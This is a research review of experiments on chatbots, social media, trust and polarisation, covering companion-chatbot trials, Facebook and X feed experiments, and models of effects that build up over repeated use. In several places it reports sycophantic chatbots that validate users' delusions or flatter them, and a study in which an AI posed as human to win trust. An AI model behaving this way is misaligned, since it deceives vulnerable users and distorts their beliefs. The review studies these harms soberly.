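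Randomized trials give clearer evidence of cause, and most have found that chatbots have little effect on social life. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika, a popular AI companion, or playing word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. The Replika users reported a stronger desire for company and someone to talk to than the other group after the first and second weeks, but not after the third. The study was small, with 155 people completing it, but if the chatbot were replacing human company, its users would probably want that company less.

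*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial, which varied how far a chatbot went to befriend its users. The researchers directly adjusted the model's internal activity to make it warmer or colder by degrees. About 2,000 British adults talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The warmer versions left people's social health, a combined measure of loneliness and social connection, 0.04 standard deviations better than the colder ones did (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10), so warmth made little difference in either direction. The trial is weaker evidence about the effects of chatbot use itself, because everyone used a chatbot and the researchers did not randomly assign people to the separate group who used one only once.

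*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. On average, participants ended up slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The study had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes. Participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier and socialised less than the others, even after the researchers adjusted for how lonely and sociable they were at the start. But participants chose how long to use it, and someone having a bad month might talk to a chatbot more and see friends less.

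UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes the trial that bears most closely on strangers, an experiment with 296 students in their first term at university. Every day for two weeks, each student either texted the same randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend", or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot worked no better than the journal. Students who chat with a machine instead of a stranger may therefore miss a benefit without being harmed by the machine itself. They may also miss learning that a random fellow student is friendly, an experience that could build generalised trust.

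Some research has found benefits from AI companions. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports that they relieved loneliness about as well as interacting with another person did. This may hold for the hour after a conversation but less so over a university term. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, describes research in which companions improved users' mental health but may have harmed their offline relationships.

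On this evidence, ten minutes a day with a chatbot does little to most adults' social lives within a month. Much less is known about people who talk to one for hours a day. If chatbots made these heavy users lonelier, their trust in others could fall too. Guingrich and Graziano cite research suggesting that chronically lonely people may become more distrustful of others. Heavy users could also lose companionship if a chatbot's flattery makes them less willing to apologise after a quarrel.

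### Comparison with a patient machine

A chatbot never gets tired, and users don't need to ask about its day. People who get used to this might come to find others selfish or slow by comparison, even if they spend as much time with other people as before.

Volpato and colleagues collected diaries and interviews from 24 people who often used general chatbots for emotional support. All 24 mentioned convenience, and one wrote that the chatbot is "there whenever I'm in trouble". Most saw fewer social and privacy risks in confiding in a chatbot than in a person. The participants had already chosen to use AI this way, and their praise for its availability does not show that they resented other people for being less available.

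The most direct evidence that people compare unfavourably with chatbots is still Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that users of their sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with real social interactions. Teixeira, Shergill and Laban (2026) argue in *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks* that habits formed with chatbots will spread into dealings with other people and through social networks. That may happen, but people don't automatically hold chatbots and other people to the same standard. Few think less of their friends for knowing fewer facts than a search engine, for example. A chatbot would lower their opinion of others only if they came to believe that a decent person should be as patient as the chatbot.

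The appeal of a very friendly chatbot may also fade. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale after the first conversation, but only 4 points more after the twentieth. Participants also felt less understood over the month, whichever version they had. However, those with a warmer version ended the month about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. People can evidently keep wanting a chatbot's company while enjoying it less, so they won't necessarily return to their friends when the enjoyment fades.

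Seeing machines as more human could make people see each other as less human. Guingrich and Graziano cite an experiment in which participants watched a video of a robot either dancing or moving objects. Those who saw it dance were afterwards more willing to condone inhumane treatment of service workers. This is one study of a robot on video, and nobody seems to have tested whether months of conversation with a chatbot have a similar effect.

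In *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives* (2025), Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues let people compare humans and machines in a version of the trust game. In each round, a player called the selector could send a question to each of two candidates, then either keep ten points or give them all to one candidate. The experimenters tripled the gift, and the candidate had already decided how much of the 30 points to return. In some groups, half the candidates were bots running on GPT-4o.

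When labels showed which candidates were bots, selectors avoided them at first but gradually came to prefer them. This preference was reasonable, because bots returned about 19 points on average and humans about 12. A bot gives up nothing by returning points, since it has no use for them. Selectors could still prefer bots without thinking badly of people, because the average human also returned more than the ten points invested. The comparison would lower generalised trust only if it made people underestimate how much humans return.

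### Suspicion that a message came from AI

If anyone can have an AI system write an apology or a dating profile, readers may begin to doubt all of them. This could affect people who never use a chatbot.

In 2019, before ChatGPT existed, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked people to rate the trustworthiness of Airbnb hosts from their profiles. When participants believed AI had written every profile, they trusted the hosts about as much as when they believed people had written them all. But when they thought the profiles were a mix of AI and human writing, they distrusted the hosts whose profiles they suspected AI had written. The researchers called this the "Replicant Effect". *Social Media Clones* (Liu, Shirvani and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar result for emails. Readers trusted the writers less when they learned that AI had helped.

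In 2023 Jess Hohenstein and colleagues studied live text conversations in which AI suggested replies. Participants saw partners who used more of the suggestions as more cooperative and friendly, but saw partners they suspected of using suggestions as less so.

Later and larger studies have confirmed that people think less of those who admit to using AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants, who trusted people less after those people disclosed using AI, whether or not the participants had already suspected it. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) reviews research on the reasons, which include believing that the sender made little effort and was insincere. It also reports that users of AI writing tools find them acceptable for formal messages but inauthentic for messages to people they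 are close to.

In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), participants read a message in which someone apologised or blamed another person, with or without a label saying that AI had helped. They then estimated how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to send such a message. With the label, participants thought the message revealed less about the sender's character.

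Bayes' rule shows why this could be reasonable. Suppose Leah thinks a new colleague is equally likely to be considerate or inconsiderate. The colleague misses a meeting and sends a thoughtful apology. If 60% of considerate people would write one, but only 20% of inconsiderate people would, the apology is three times as likely from a considerate person, and Leah should be 75% confident that the colleague is considerate. If AI makes such apologies easy to write, the figures might rise to 80% and 60%. The apology is then only 1.33 times as likely from a considerate person, and her confidence should rise to just 57%.

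Leah has lost a reason to trust her colleague, but she hasn't gained a reason to distrust him. She would also learn less from a rude message if AI might have written it, so she has to rely more on what she already believes about people in general. Suspicion of AI may therefore do more damage where generalised trust is already low, because people there need more evidence before they trust a stranger, and the suspicion leaves strangers fewer ways to provide it.

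Experiments with money suggest that uncertainty about whether one is dealing with a person or an AI need not lower trust. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024) had 3,552 people play economic games, including the trust game. They behaved less trustingly and cooperatively when they knew that ChatGPT was deciding for the other player. But when they didn't know whether they faced a person or ChatGPT, they earned about as much as people who knew that they were playing with a human.

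Jiang and colleagues found that selectors credited humans with the bots' generosity when the bots had no labels and players did not know that any were present. In the first round, selectors expected human candidates to return about 12 points, roughly what the humans did return. By the last round they expected nearly 14, while the humans returned fewer than 10. Even so, selectors invested somewhat less often than those in all-human groups (86% of the time against 93%), though this difference could be due to chance. If people later learned that the generous players were bots, their opinion of others might fall again.

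People can also fail to suspect AI when they have good reason to. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, had 22 people exchange messages for a week with a human and with an AI system that pretended to be human. They ended up trusting the AI more. 20 of the 22 correctly identified which partner was the AI, but only after the researchers told them that one of the two was. Someone who has been deceived like this might reasonably become warier of strangers online, but the study did not address whether that wariness extends to people such as neighbours.

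Suspicion could also spread in political campaigns. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to consider a hypothetical contact from a campaign. The contact came from either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and aimed either to inform people or to persuade them on an issue they cared about. In both countries, people saw contact from the chatbot as less acceptable, less beneficial and more threatening to their freedom to form their own opinions than contact from a human. They were also more inclined to avoid future contact and trusted the organisation responsible less.

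Participants reacted similarly to openly persuasive contact, so some of their dislike of AI outreach may resemble an ordinary dislike of being canvassed. They also judged a description of the outreach without being contacted themselves. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch argue that this is realistic, because most people will hear about AI campaigning in the news before they encounter it. However, participants lost trust in organisations, and a voter can resent a party for sending a chatbot but still trust the volunteer who knocks on the door, or even trust the volunteer more for coming in person.

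Suspicion of AI is the best documented of these threats to trust, but people in the experiments directed it at particular senders and organisations. The 32 social media users whom Liu and colleagues interviewed expected more general scepticism if AI "clones" began posting and replying on people's behalf, but this is so far only a forecast.

### Do distrustful people turn to AI?

If a future survey finds that people who confide in chatbots are less trusting than everyone else, chatbots might have made them less trusting, or those people might have turned to chatbots because they already distrusted others.

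*Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025) provides some evidence for the second explanation. The researchers asked 55 Colombian students whom they would turn to for guidance in 30 situations, such as needing to know when the light bulb was invented or wanting revenge on someone. The options were an AI system, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest. Students chose adults 35% of the time and AI 28%. AI was most popular for factual questions, and people for social and moral ones. Students who trusted priests, peers and adults less chose AI more often. The researchers call this "deferred trust", meaning that people who distrust other humans rely on AI instead.

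The study is weak evidence for such a general claim. It used a machine-learning model with many predictors on only 55 people, 45 of them women, and such models can easily find patterns that would not recur in another class. Distrust of priests is also different from distrust of people in general. Because the students answered everything at about the same time, the study can't show which came first. But the idea is plausible, and it fits *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users in which those with smaller social networks were more likely to use chatbots for companionship.

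A correlation between distrust and using chatbots for company could be misleading, because it could arise even if chatbots had no effect on anyone's trust. Suppose that 34% of 10,000 adults trust most people, as in the American surveys, and that 5% of distrustful people use a chatbot for company, compared with 2.5% of trusting people. About 4% of all the adults would then use one for company.

| | Trusting | Distrustful | Share who are trusting |
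|---|---|---|---|
| Use a chatbot for company | 85 | 330 | 20% |
| Don't | 3,315 | 6,270 | 35% |

A survey would find that users of companion chatbots were 14 points less trusting than other people, a gap larger than the decline in Americans' trust since 1972. A journalist could report this accurately and still leave readers believing that chatbots reduce trust.

A third factor could also produce the correlation. Moving to an unfamiliar city, for example, may make someone warier of people and also lead them to start talking to a chatbot. Age alone could produce the correlation, since younger Americans are less trusting and more likely to use chatbots. Statisticians can adjust for age, but not for factors that nobody has measured.

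Surveying the same people repeatedly helps, because a cause has to come before its effect. If trust fell only after people started using a chatbot, distrust could hardly have led them to it. Researchers could still mistake the effect of the young man's move for an effect of the chatbot if he began using it in his first week and took six months to become wary of his neighbours. The effects might also run both ways, as Folk and Dunn's results suggest for loneliness. Distrustful people might turn to chatbots and become more distrustful as a result.

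Randomly assigning people to use a chatbot separates its effect on trust from any tendency of distrustful people to seek chatbots out. But the participants use it because a researcher asked them to, and most have friends and no strong distrust of others. Someone who already distrusted people before turning to a chatbot might respond quite differently. The chatbot could confirm their low opinion of others, or it could encourage them to contact an old friend after months without any such encouragement.

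## What experiments on social media show

Researchers have tested whether social media makes people more hostile to each other by paying people to leave a platform or by changing what appears in their feeds, the streams of posts that platforms such as Facebook and X show each user. They have mostly found small effects or none. Both sides of the argument about chatbots treat social media as the precedent and assume that it did make people more hostile. Matthews and Kotran hope that chatbots will undo some of the damage from feeds, while Brady and Finkel expect AI to add to it.

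### Leaving the platform

In 2018 Hunt Allcott and three colleagues paid American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the midterm elections. Afterwards, those who had left knew less about the news than those who had stayed, and their opinions on political issues were 0.10 standard deviations less polarised. Their affective polarisation was 0.06 standard deviations lower, but this difference could be due to chance.

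In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test with Meta, which owns both platforms. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. A randomly chosen 27% received $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks before the presidential election. The rest received $25 to stay off for one week, so that both groups were paid to leave.

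Leaving either platform lowered affective polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations, but this effect was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. They could rule out any effect on issue polarisation larger than 0.04 standard deviations. As in 2018, people who left Facebook knew less about the news. They may also have believed fewer false stories, though that result was not significant after the correction.

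The two experiments may have had different results because Americans hear about politics from many sources in a presidential election year, so leaving one platform makes less difference. The participants were also unusual, since only 52,821 of the 10.6 million Facebook users Meta invited agreed to take part and were willing to deactivate their accounts. People who would not give up Facebook for $150 might have responded differently.

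The results of these experiments also depend on what people do instead of using social media. Participants who left Facebook spent about 11 more minutes a day on Instagram, other social media and news apps, roughly a quarter of the time that the comparison group spent on Facebook's app. The researchers could not observe how participants spent the rest of the time. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, Nejla Asimovic and colleagues found in 2021 that leaving Facebook made people think worse of other ethnic groups, particularly if they lived mainly among their own group. Perhaps Facebook had been one of the few places where they met members of other groups.

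Most research of this kind comes from the United States and Western Europe. *Testing the Casual Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe* (2025) describes a planned experiment in 23 countries, in which more than 8,000 people would cut down on social media for two weeks.

### Changing the feed

Most platforms use an algorithm to choose and order the posts in each user's feed, largely by predicting what will hold their attention. During the 2020 election, academics and Meta's researchers changed these feeds in several ways.

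Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, found that the median American user got 50.4% of what they saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and 14.7% from the other side. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters from like-minded sources. The researchers then moved such sources down the feeds of some of their 23,377 participants for three months, which cut the like-minded share from about 54% to 36%. They found no measurable effect on any of eight sets of attitudes, including affective polarisation and ideological extremity.

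This treatment changed people's political reading less than it might seem. Only about 7% of what the median user saw on Facebook was political. Posts from sources with no clear political leaning replaced most of the missing like-minded posts, and participants became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw.

In another of the studies, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), researchers replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. Participants spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes did not detectably change. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown* reports that attitudes also did not detectably change when the researchers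 removed reshared posts.

Feeds may still affect politics despite these results. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, but affective polarisation in the United States has grown by only about 0.02 standard deviations a year since 1978. They could therefore have missed an effect equal to four or five years of that growth. The participants had also been using algorithmic feeds for years before their feeds were changed.

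### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested whether turning on a feed algorithm has the same effect as turning one off. Users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, and 76% of the participants used the algorithmic one before the experiment. The researchers randomly assigned all participants to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, so some switched to the algorithm, some switched away from it, and the rest kept the feed they had. In total, 4,965 participants completed the final survey.

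The table shows how those who switched compared with similar users who did not, in percentage points.

| Political view | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |

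All three changes in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second is. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations to the right. The estimate for switching it off was also to the right, by 0.02, whereas an opposite effect would have been a move of about 0.12 to the left. Neither switch changed affective polarisation or which party people identified with.

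The algorithm showed users somewhat more conservative content and many more posts from political activists, while posts from news organisations fell from 27% of the feed to 11%. Gauthier and colleagues think removing the algorithm made so little difference because users kept following accounts they had found through it. For example, a user who follows a conservative activist after seeing their posts in the algorithmic feed will still see that activist in the chronological feed, which consists of posts from followed accounts.

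The researchers' data fit this explanation. People whose algorithm was switched on became more likely to follow conservative activists. By the end, their chronological feeds would have contained 9 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People whose algorithm was switched off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

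This could also explain why the Meta studies found so little effect. Their participants had presumably followed many accounts at an algorithm's suggestion, and kept following them when their feeds changed. People who deactivate their own accounts stop seeing posts from the accounts they follow, which might be why deactivation sometimes has political effects when changing the feed does not. In the 2020 experiment, leaving Facebook may have slightly reduced support for Trump, though the estimate just missed the researchers' threshold for significance.

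However, the experiment on X compared two sets of people, rather than switching the algorithm on and then off again for the same people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and heavier users of X. Adjusting for such differences did not change the result, but people who reject the default setting may differ in ways the researchers did not measure. The effects also seemed to come from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats, so an algorithm with a different slant might affect different people.

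### Hiding hostile posts

The most hostile posts may matter more than the political balance of a feed. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a browser extension that reordered posts on X as people read them. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as dislike of opponents, support for political violence and distrust of people in general. The researchers classed a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them.

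*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,256 American partisans used a browser extension for ten days in the summer of 2024. Their social media feeds were unchanged for the first three days. For the next week, the extension moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds, added more hostile posts to others', and left the rest unchanged. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 points warmer on a feeling thermometer than their comparison group did (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and those who saw more rated it 2.5 points colder (0.2 to 4.8).

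According to Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature*, two points is about as much as Americans' feelings towards the other party change in three years. The researchers took their last measurement the day after the experiment ended, so this comparison makes the effect sound more durable than the evidence shows. Participants felt less angry and sad while reading the calmer feed, but not in the survey afterwards.

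A longer experiment suggests that such effects can continue for as long as the feed stays different. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five new ways of ranking posts on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 election, with 9,386 participants. One promoted posts that showed qualities like curiosity and compassion while demoting insults and outrage. Another added news from reliable outlets across the political spectrum. On average, the five reduced the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by 1.5 points and an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. Participants became a little warmer towards the other side and a little cooler towards their own.

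Stray and colleagues could change feeds only on desktop computers, and most people read social media on their phones, so changing feeds on phones too might have a larger effect. Still, months of exposure in their study did not produce a bigger effect than Piccardi and colleagues found after one week. The two studies changed different posts, so comparing them can't settle whether such effects accumulate, but the comparison offers no support for the prediction that small daily effects of chatbots will add up over the years.

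### Showing people the other side

If echo chambers cause hostility, hearing from opponents should reduce it. In an experiment reported in 2018, Christopher Bail and colleagues paid Democrats and Republicans to spend a month following a Twitter account that reposted 24 messages a day from the other side's politicians and commentators. The Republicans became more conservative. The Democrats became slightly more liberal, but that change could have been due to chance. In 2022 Martin Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to show Twitter users the kind of feed that someone on the other side sees, but this did not help the users understand why their opponents held their views.

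In a 2021 study, Ro'ee Levy invited people on Facebook to subscribe to news outlets from the other political side. This made them slightly less hostile to their opponents, by about one point on the feeling thermometer, but did not change their political opinions. News articles are generally less combative than posts by politicians and pundits, which may be why people reacted better to them. The warm, self-deprecating bots in the synthetic contact studies were even less like the opponents people tend to meet on Twitter.

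Stray and colleagues replaced some political posts with ones that defied stereotypes, such as a post by a liberal taking a conservative position. This alone did not significantly reduce affective polarisation, and participants reported somewhat worse experiences on social media.

The results for affective polarisation are more alike than their descriptions suggest:

| Experiment | What changed | Affective polarisation, in standard deviations |
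|---|---|---|
| Deactivation, 2018 | Four weeks off Facebook | −0.06, not significant |
| Allcott and colleagues | Six weeks off Facebook | −0.03, not significant |
| Levy, 2021 | Subscriptions to news from the other side | −0.03, significant |
| Stray and colleagues | New ways of ranking posts | −0.03, significant |

Allcott and colleagues described their estimate as close to zero, while Stray and colleagues presented an estimate of almost the same size as evidence that better algorithms can reduce polarisation. Changing what one person sees on social media for a few weeks or months can probably affect hostility a little, by about as much as it has grown nationally in one or two years.

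### Trust in strangers

Few of these experiments measured generalised trust. Piccardi and colleagues measured it with one question, answered on a scale from 0 to 100, and found no significant effect.

Stray and colleagues report that their new feeds raised generalised trust by 1.7 points out of 100. This is the most direct experimental evidence that a change to social media can affect trust in strangers, but it is weak. Trust was one of many secondary outcomes, the result only just passes the usual threshold for significance, and only 3,739 participants completed the final survey. The supplement also describes a scale on which 0 means that most people can be trusted and 100 means that "you can't be too careful". A higher score therefore indicates more trust only if the researchers reversed the scale before their analysis, as their interpretation implies they did.

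Other evidence comes from the spread of the internet. Fabio Sabatini and Francesco Sarracino found that Italians who used sites such as Facebook and Twitter trusted other people less. Distrustful people might be more drawn to social media, so the researchers used differences in broadband access that resulted from the layout of the old telephone network. This method works only if areas with and without broadband did not differ in other ways that affect trust, which is hard to verify. In data from 116 countries, Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya found that confidence in government fell as mobile internet spread. But confidence in government is different from trust in other people, and some of those who lost it had learned about real corruption.

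Social media can't have caused most of the long decline in Americans' trust. In the General Social Survey, the share who said that most people can be trusted had already fallen to about a third by the mid-1990s, a decade before Facebook existed.

Opinion, hostility and trust evidently do not always change together. X's algorithm changed people's opinions but not their hostility towards the other party, whereas opposing news on Facebook changed hostility but not opinions. Hiding hostile posts made people feel warmer towards their opponents without detectably changing their trust in people generally. A study finding that chatbots change one of the three would therefore be weak evidence about the other two.

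### What carries over to chatbots

A chatbot differs from a feed in several ways, and each affects how much these experiments reveal about it.

As Williams argues, people can concede a point to a chatbot without losing face in public. Insulting an opponent in a private chat also earns them no likes, whereas it might on X. But on X a stranger might correct a false claim about Republicans, and in a private chat only the chatbot can. None of the experiments above varied who could see a user's posts, so they can't be used to estimate how much the audience matters.

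A chat also has no angry strangers in it. The social media experiments support the convergence argument best on this point, because people who saw fewer hostile posts warmed to their opponents. Leah may become slightly less hostile if she spends half an hour with a chatbot instead of on X, but she gains nothing if the chatbot replaces time she would have spent cooking. The benefit is also likely to be small. Piccardi and colleagues removed about 90% of the hostile posts from people's feeds and found a two-point change, and they had recruited only people who saw a fair amount of politics on X. A chatbot that joins in when Leah complains about Republicans could also expose her to some of the hostility she avoided by staying off X.

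Social media feeds show people politics whether or not they ask for it, while a chatbot mostly answers questions. This limits a chatbot's reach, as the researchers found when theirs had trouble bringing up basic income. But people pay far more attention to an answer they have asked for than to a post they scroll past. Someone who uses Facebook for 43 minutes a day, 7% of it on politics, sees about three minutes of politics a day. A ten-minute chatbot conversation every three days would take about as much time. The companies' aims may also differ, if AI firms really do profit from accuracy and social media firms from attention.

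The effects of agreement are harder to compare between social media and chatbots. Facebook users already got half of what they saw from people who shared their politics, and cutting that by a third had no measurable effect. This is a reason to doubt that people become more extreme just because they often hear their own views. But Facebook posts are written for a general audience, while a sycophantic chatbot tells users that they personally are right, answers their particular doubts and can do the same about a family quarrel. Rathje and colleagues found a measurable effect on political opinions after one conversation with such a chatbot, so the Facebook result can't be assumed to apply to chatbots.

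Finally, the effect of X's algorithm seemed to last because of the accounts users followed, and chatbot users have no such list. A chatbot's effects could still last in other ways. *AI Pandering* found that chatbots recommended different news sources to liberals and conservatives. If Ruth subscribes to a podcast that a chatbot suggested, she will still hear it after she stops using the chatbot. She might also keep a belief she formed with the chatbot's help, or stay estranged from a friend she decided not to apologise to.

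Taking chatbots away from current users may therefore reveal little about how starting to use them affected those people. If researchers paid users to give up chatbots for two months and found no change in their attitudes, chatbots might have had no effect, or an effect that lasted after people stopped using them. To find out which, researchers would also have to give chatbots to people who had never used them.

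Even a good trial's findings could become outdated. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary from a research centre at New York University, warns that later changes to a platform may invalidate earlier findings about it. Companies replace their chatbots' models every few months. People who don't use chatbots are also becoming scarcer, and the longer researchers wait, the less the remaining non-users will resemble everyone else.

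## From effects on individuals to effects on society

Lawsuits and case reports suggest that a chatbot can contribute to severe harm to an individual user, and trials measure small average changes in a few hundred or a few thousand volunteers. Estimating the effect on a society from either kind of evidence requires knowing how many people change, how long the changes last, and how they affect everyone else.

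### Individual cases and their rates

Several lawsuits allege that ChatGPT made users' delusions worse. *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the religious delusions of an Alabama woman who took her own life. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports similar allegations from a man with bipolar disorder. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI in October. A complaint is one side's account. Even if courts accepted every allegation, the suits would show that such harm can happen but not how common it is, because unharmed users have nothing to sue over.

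Collections of cases have the same limitation. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 reports that users and their relatives had sent to a support group. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the beliefs in 50 of those. More than half of all the reports mentioned social isolation, and a third mentioned the breakdown of a relationship. But the sample includes only people who chose to report harm, and Morrin and colleagues warn that it can't show how common such harm is or whether chatbots caused it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the conversations of 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them. The researchers left out logs without signs of delusion, so the study can show how delusions develop but not how often.

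Estimating how often such harms occur requires counting ordinary conversations as well as harmful ones. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over a personal decision. An automated classifier rated 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, as having severe potential to distort beliefs, for example because Claude agreed that the government was plotting against the user.

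That rate is low, so a user can reasonably expect any one conversation to be fine. But if people had 100 million conversations with a company's chatbot each day, about 76,000 of them would carry this risk.

The 76,000 conversations could involve 76,000 users once each or 5,000 users about 15 times each. Not all of them did harm. Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, though they would have missed users who adopted one without mentioning it to Claude. The risk also depends on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than others, so a company that relied on complaints would overlook many of them.

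OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had 800 million weekly users, so this would have been around 560,000 people. Some people in any large population have these conditions, so the figure doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill.

OpenAI also warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change estimates of something so rare. Suppose 0.02% of users show such signs, and the detection system catches all of them but wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. The company would report 0.07%, and about five in seven flagged users would be false alarms.

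These cases matter to the people involved and their families, but they hardly affect the national average level of trust. If 0.07% of adults lost 50 points on a 100-point trust scale, the average would fall by 0.035 points.

### Averages and extremes

Small changes in many people can move an average further than large changes in a few. Suppose a quarter of adults come to feel 2 points colder towards the other party on the feeling thermometer, which is about the change that a week of extra hostile posts on X caused. If nobody else changes, the national average falls by 0.5 points (0.25 × 2).

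A small fall in average trust can still leave many more people with very little trust. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose made a similar point about disease in 1985. He compared the blood pressure of London civil servants with that of Kenyan nomads and saw that the whole range of readings was higher in London, not just those of a sick minority. He argued that a slight rise in everyone's risk can cause more illness than a high risk in a few people.

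To apply this to hostility, suppose that warmth towards the other party follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 30 points. The coldest 5% of people are then at least 49.3 points below the average. If everyone becomes 2 points colder, that cutoff is only 47.3 points below the new average, and about 5.7% of people fall below it. In a country of 200 million adults, that is nearly 1.5 million more people with a degree of hostility previously confined to the coldest 5%.

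The table compares this with two ways of lowering the average by half a point. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Who changes | Fall in the average | Share below the old 5% line |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone falls 2 points | 2.0 | 5.7% |
| A quarter of adults fall 2 points | 0.5 | 5.2% |
| One adult in 100 falls 50 points | 0.5 | 5.5% |

If a survey reported only average trust, readers could not tell whether trust had fallen slightly among a quarter of adults or collapsed among one in a hundred, even though the collapse would put more people below the threshold.

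The calculation assumes that the people who change are a cross-section of the population, so it fails if chatbots affect the most hostile people least. It also assumes that people's feelings follow a bell curve, which thermometer ratings of the other party don't fit well. Democrats in the synthetic contact studies rated Republicans below 30 on average, so a line 49 points lower would be off the scale. The calculation suits measures on which few people score at the extremes.

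The average opinion can also stay the same while people's views move further apart. This would happen if, for instance, sycophantic chatbots made equal numbers of supporters and opponents of gun control more extreme by the same amount.

### Fading and repetition

Most of the effects measured so far came from a single conversation and faded afterwards. But people use chatbots repeatedly, so each conversation might add to any effect that remains from earlier ones.

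Suppose that each conversation changes an attitude by an amount d, and that a fraction r of any change survives until the next conversation. The total is d after one conversation, d + rd after two, and d + rd + r²d after three. After n conversations it is:

total = d × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

As n grows, rⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total levels off at d / (1 − r). If half of each change remains by the next conversation, even a thousand conversations can't produce more than twice the effect of one.

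Several experiments give a value for r. In one, reported in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for lower college fees. Support rose by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, and 0.206 points of that increase remained five weeks later.

| Conversation | Interval | Fraction surviving (r) | Levels off at |
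|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with a "Republican" bot | 1 week | 0.11 | 1.12d |
| American voters with a bot supporting a candidate | About 6 weeks | 0.33 | 1.5d |
| Immigration and college fees | 5 weeks | 0.57 | 2.3d |

These limits assume one conversation per interval, and more frequent conversations would raise them. If an effect fades at a steady rate and 11% of it remains after a week, about 73% carries over from each day to the next, and the combined effect of daily conversations would level off at 3.7d.

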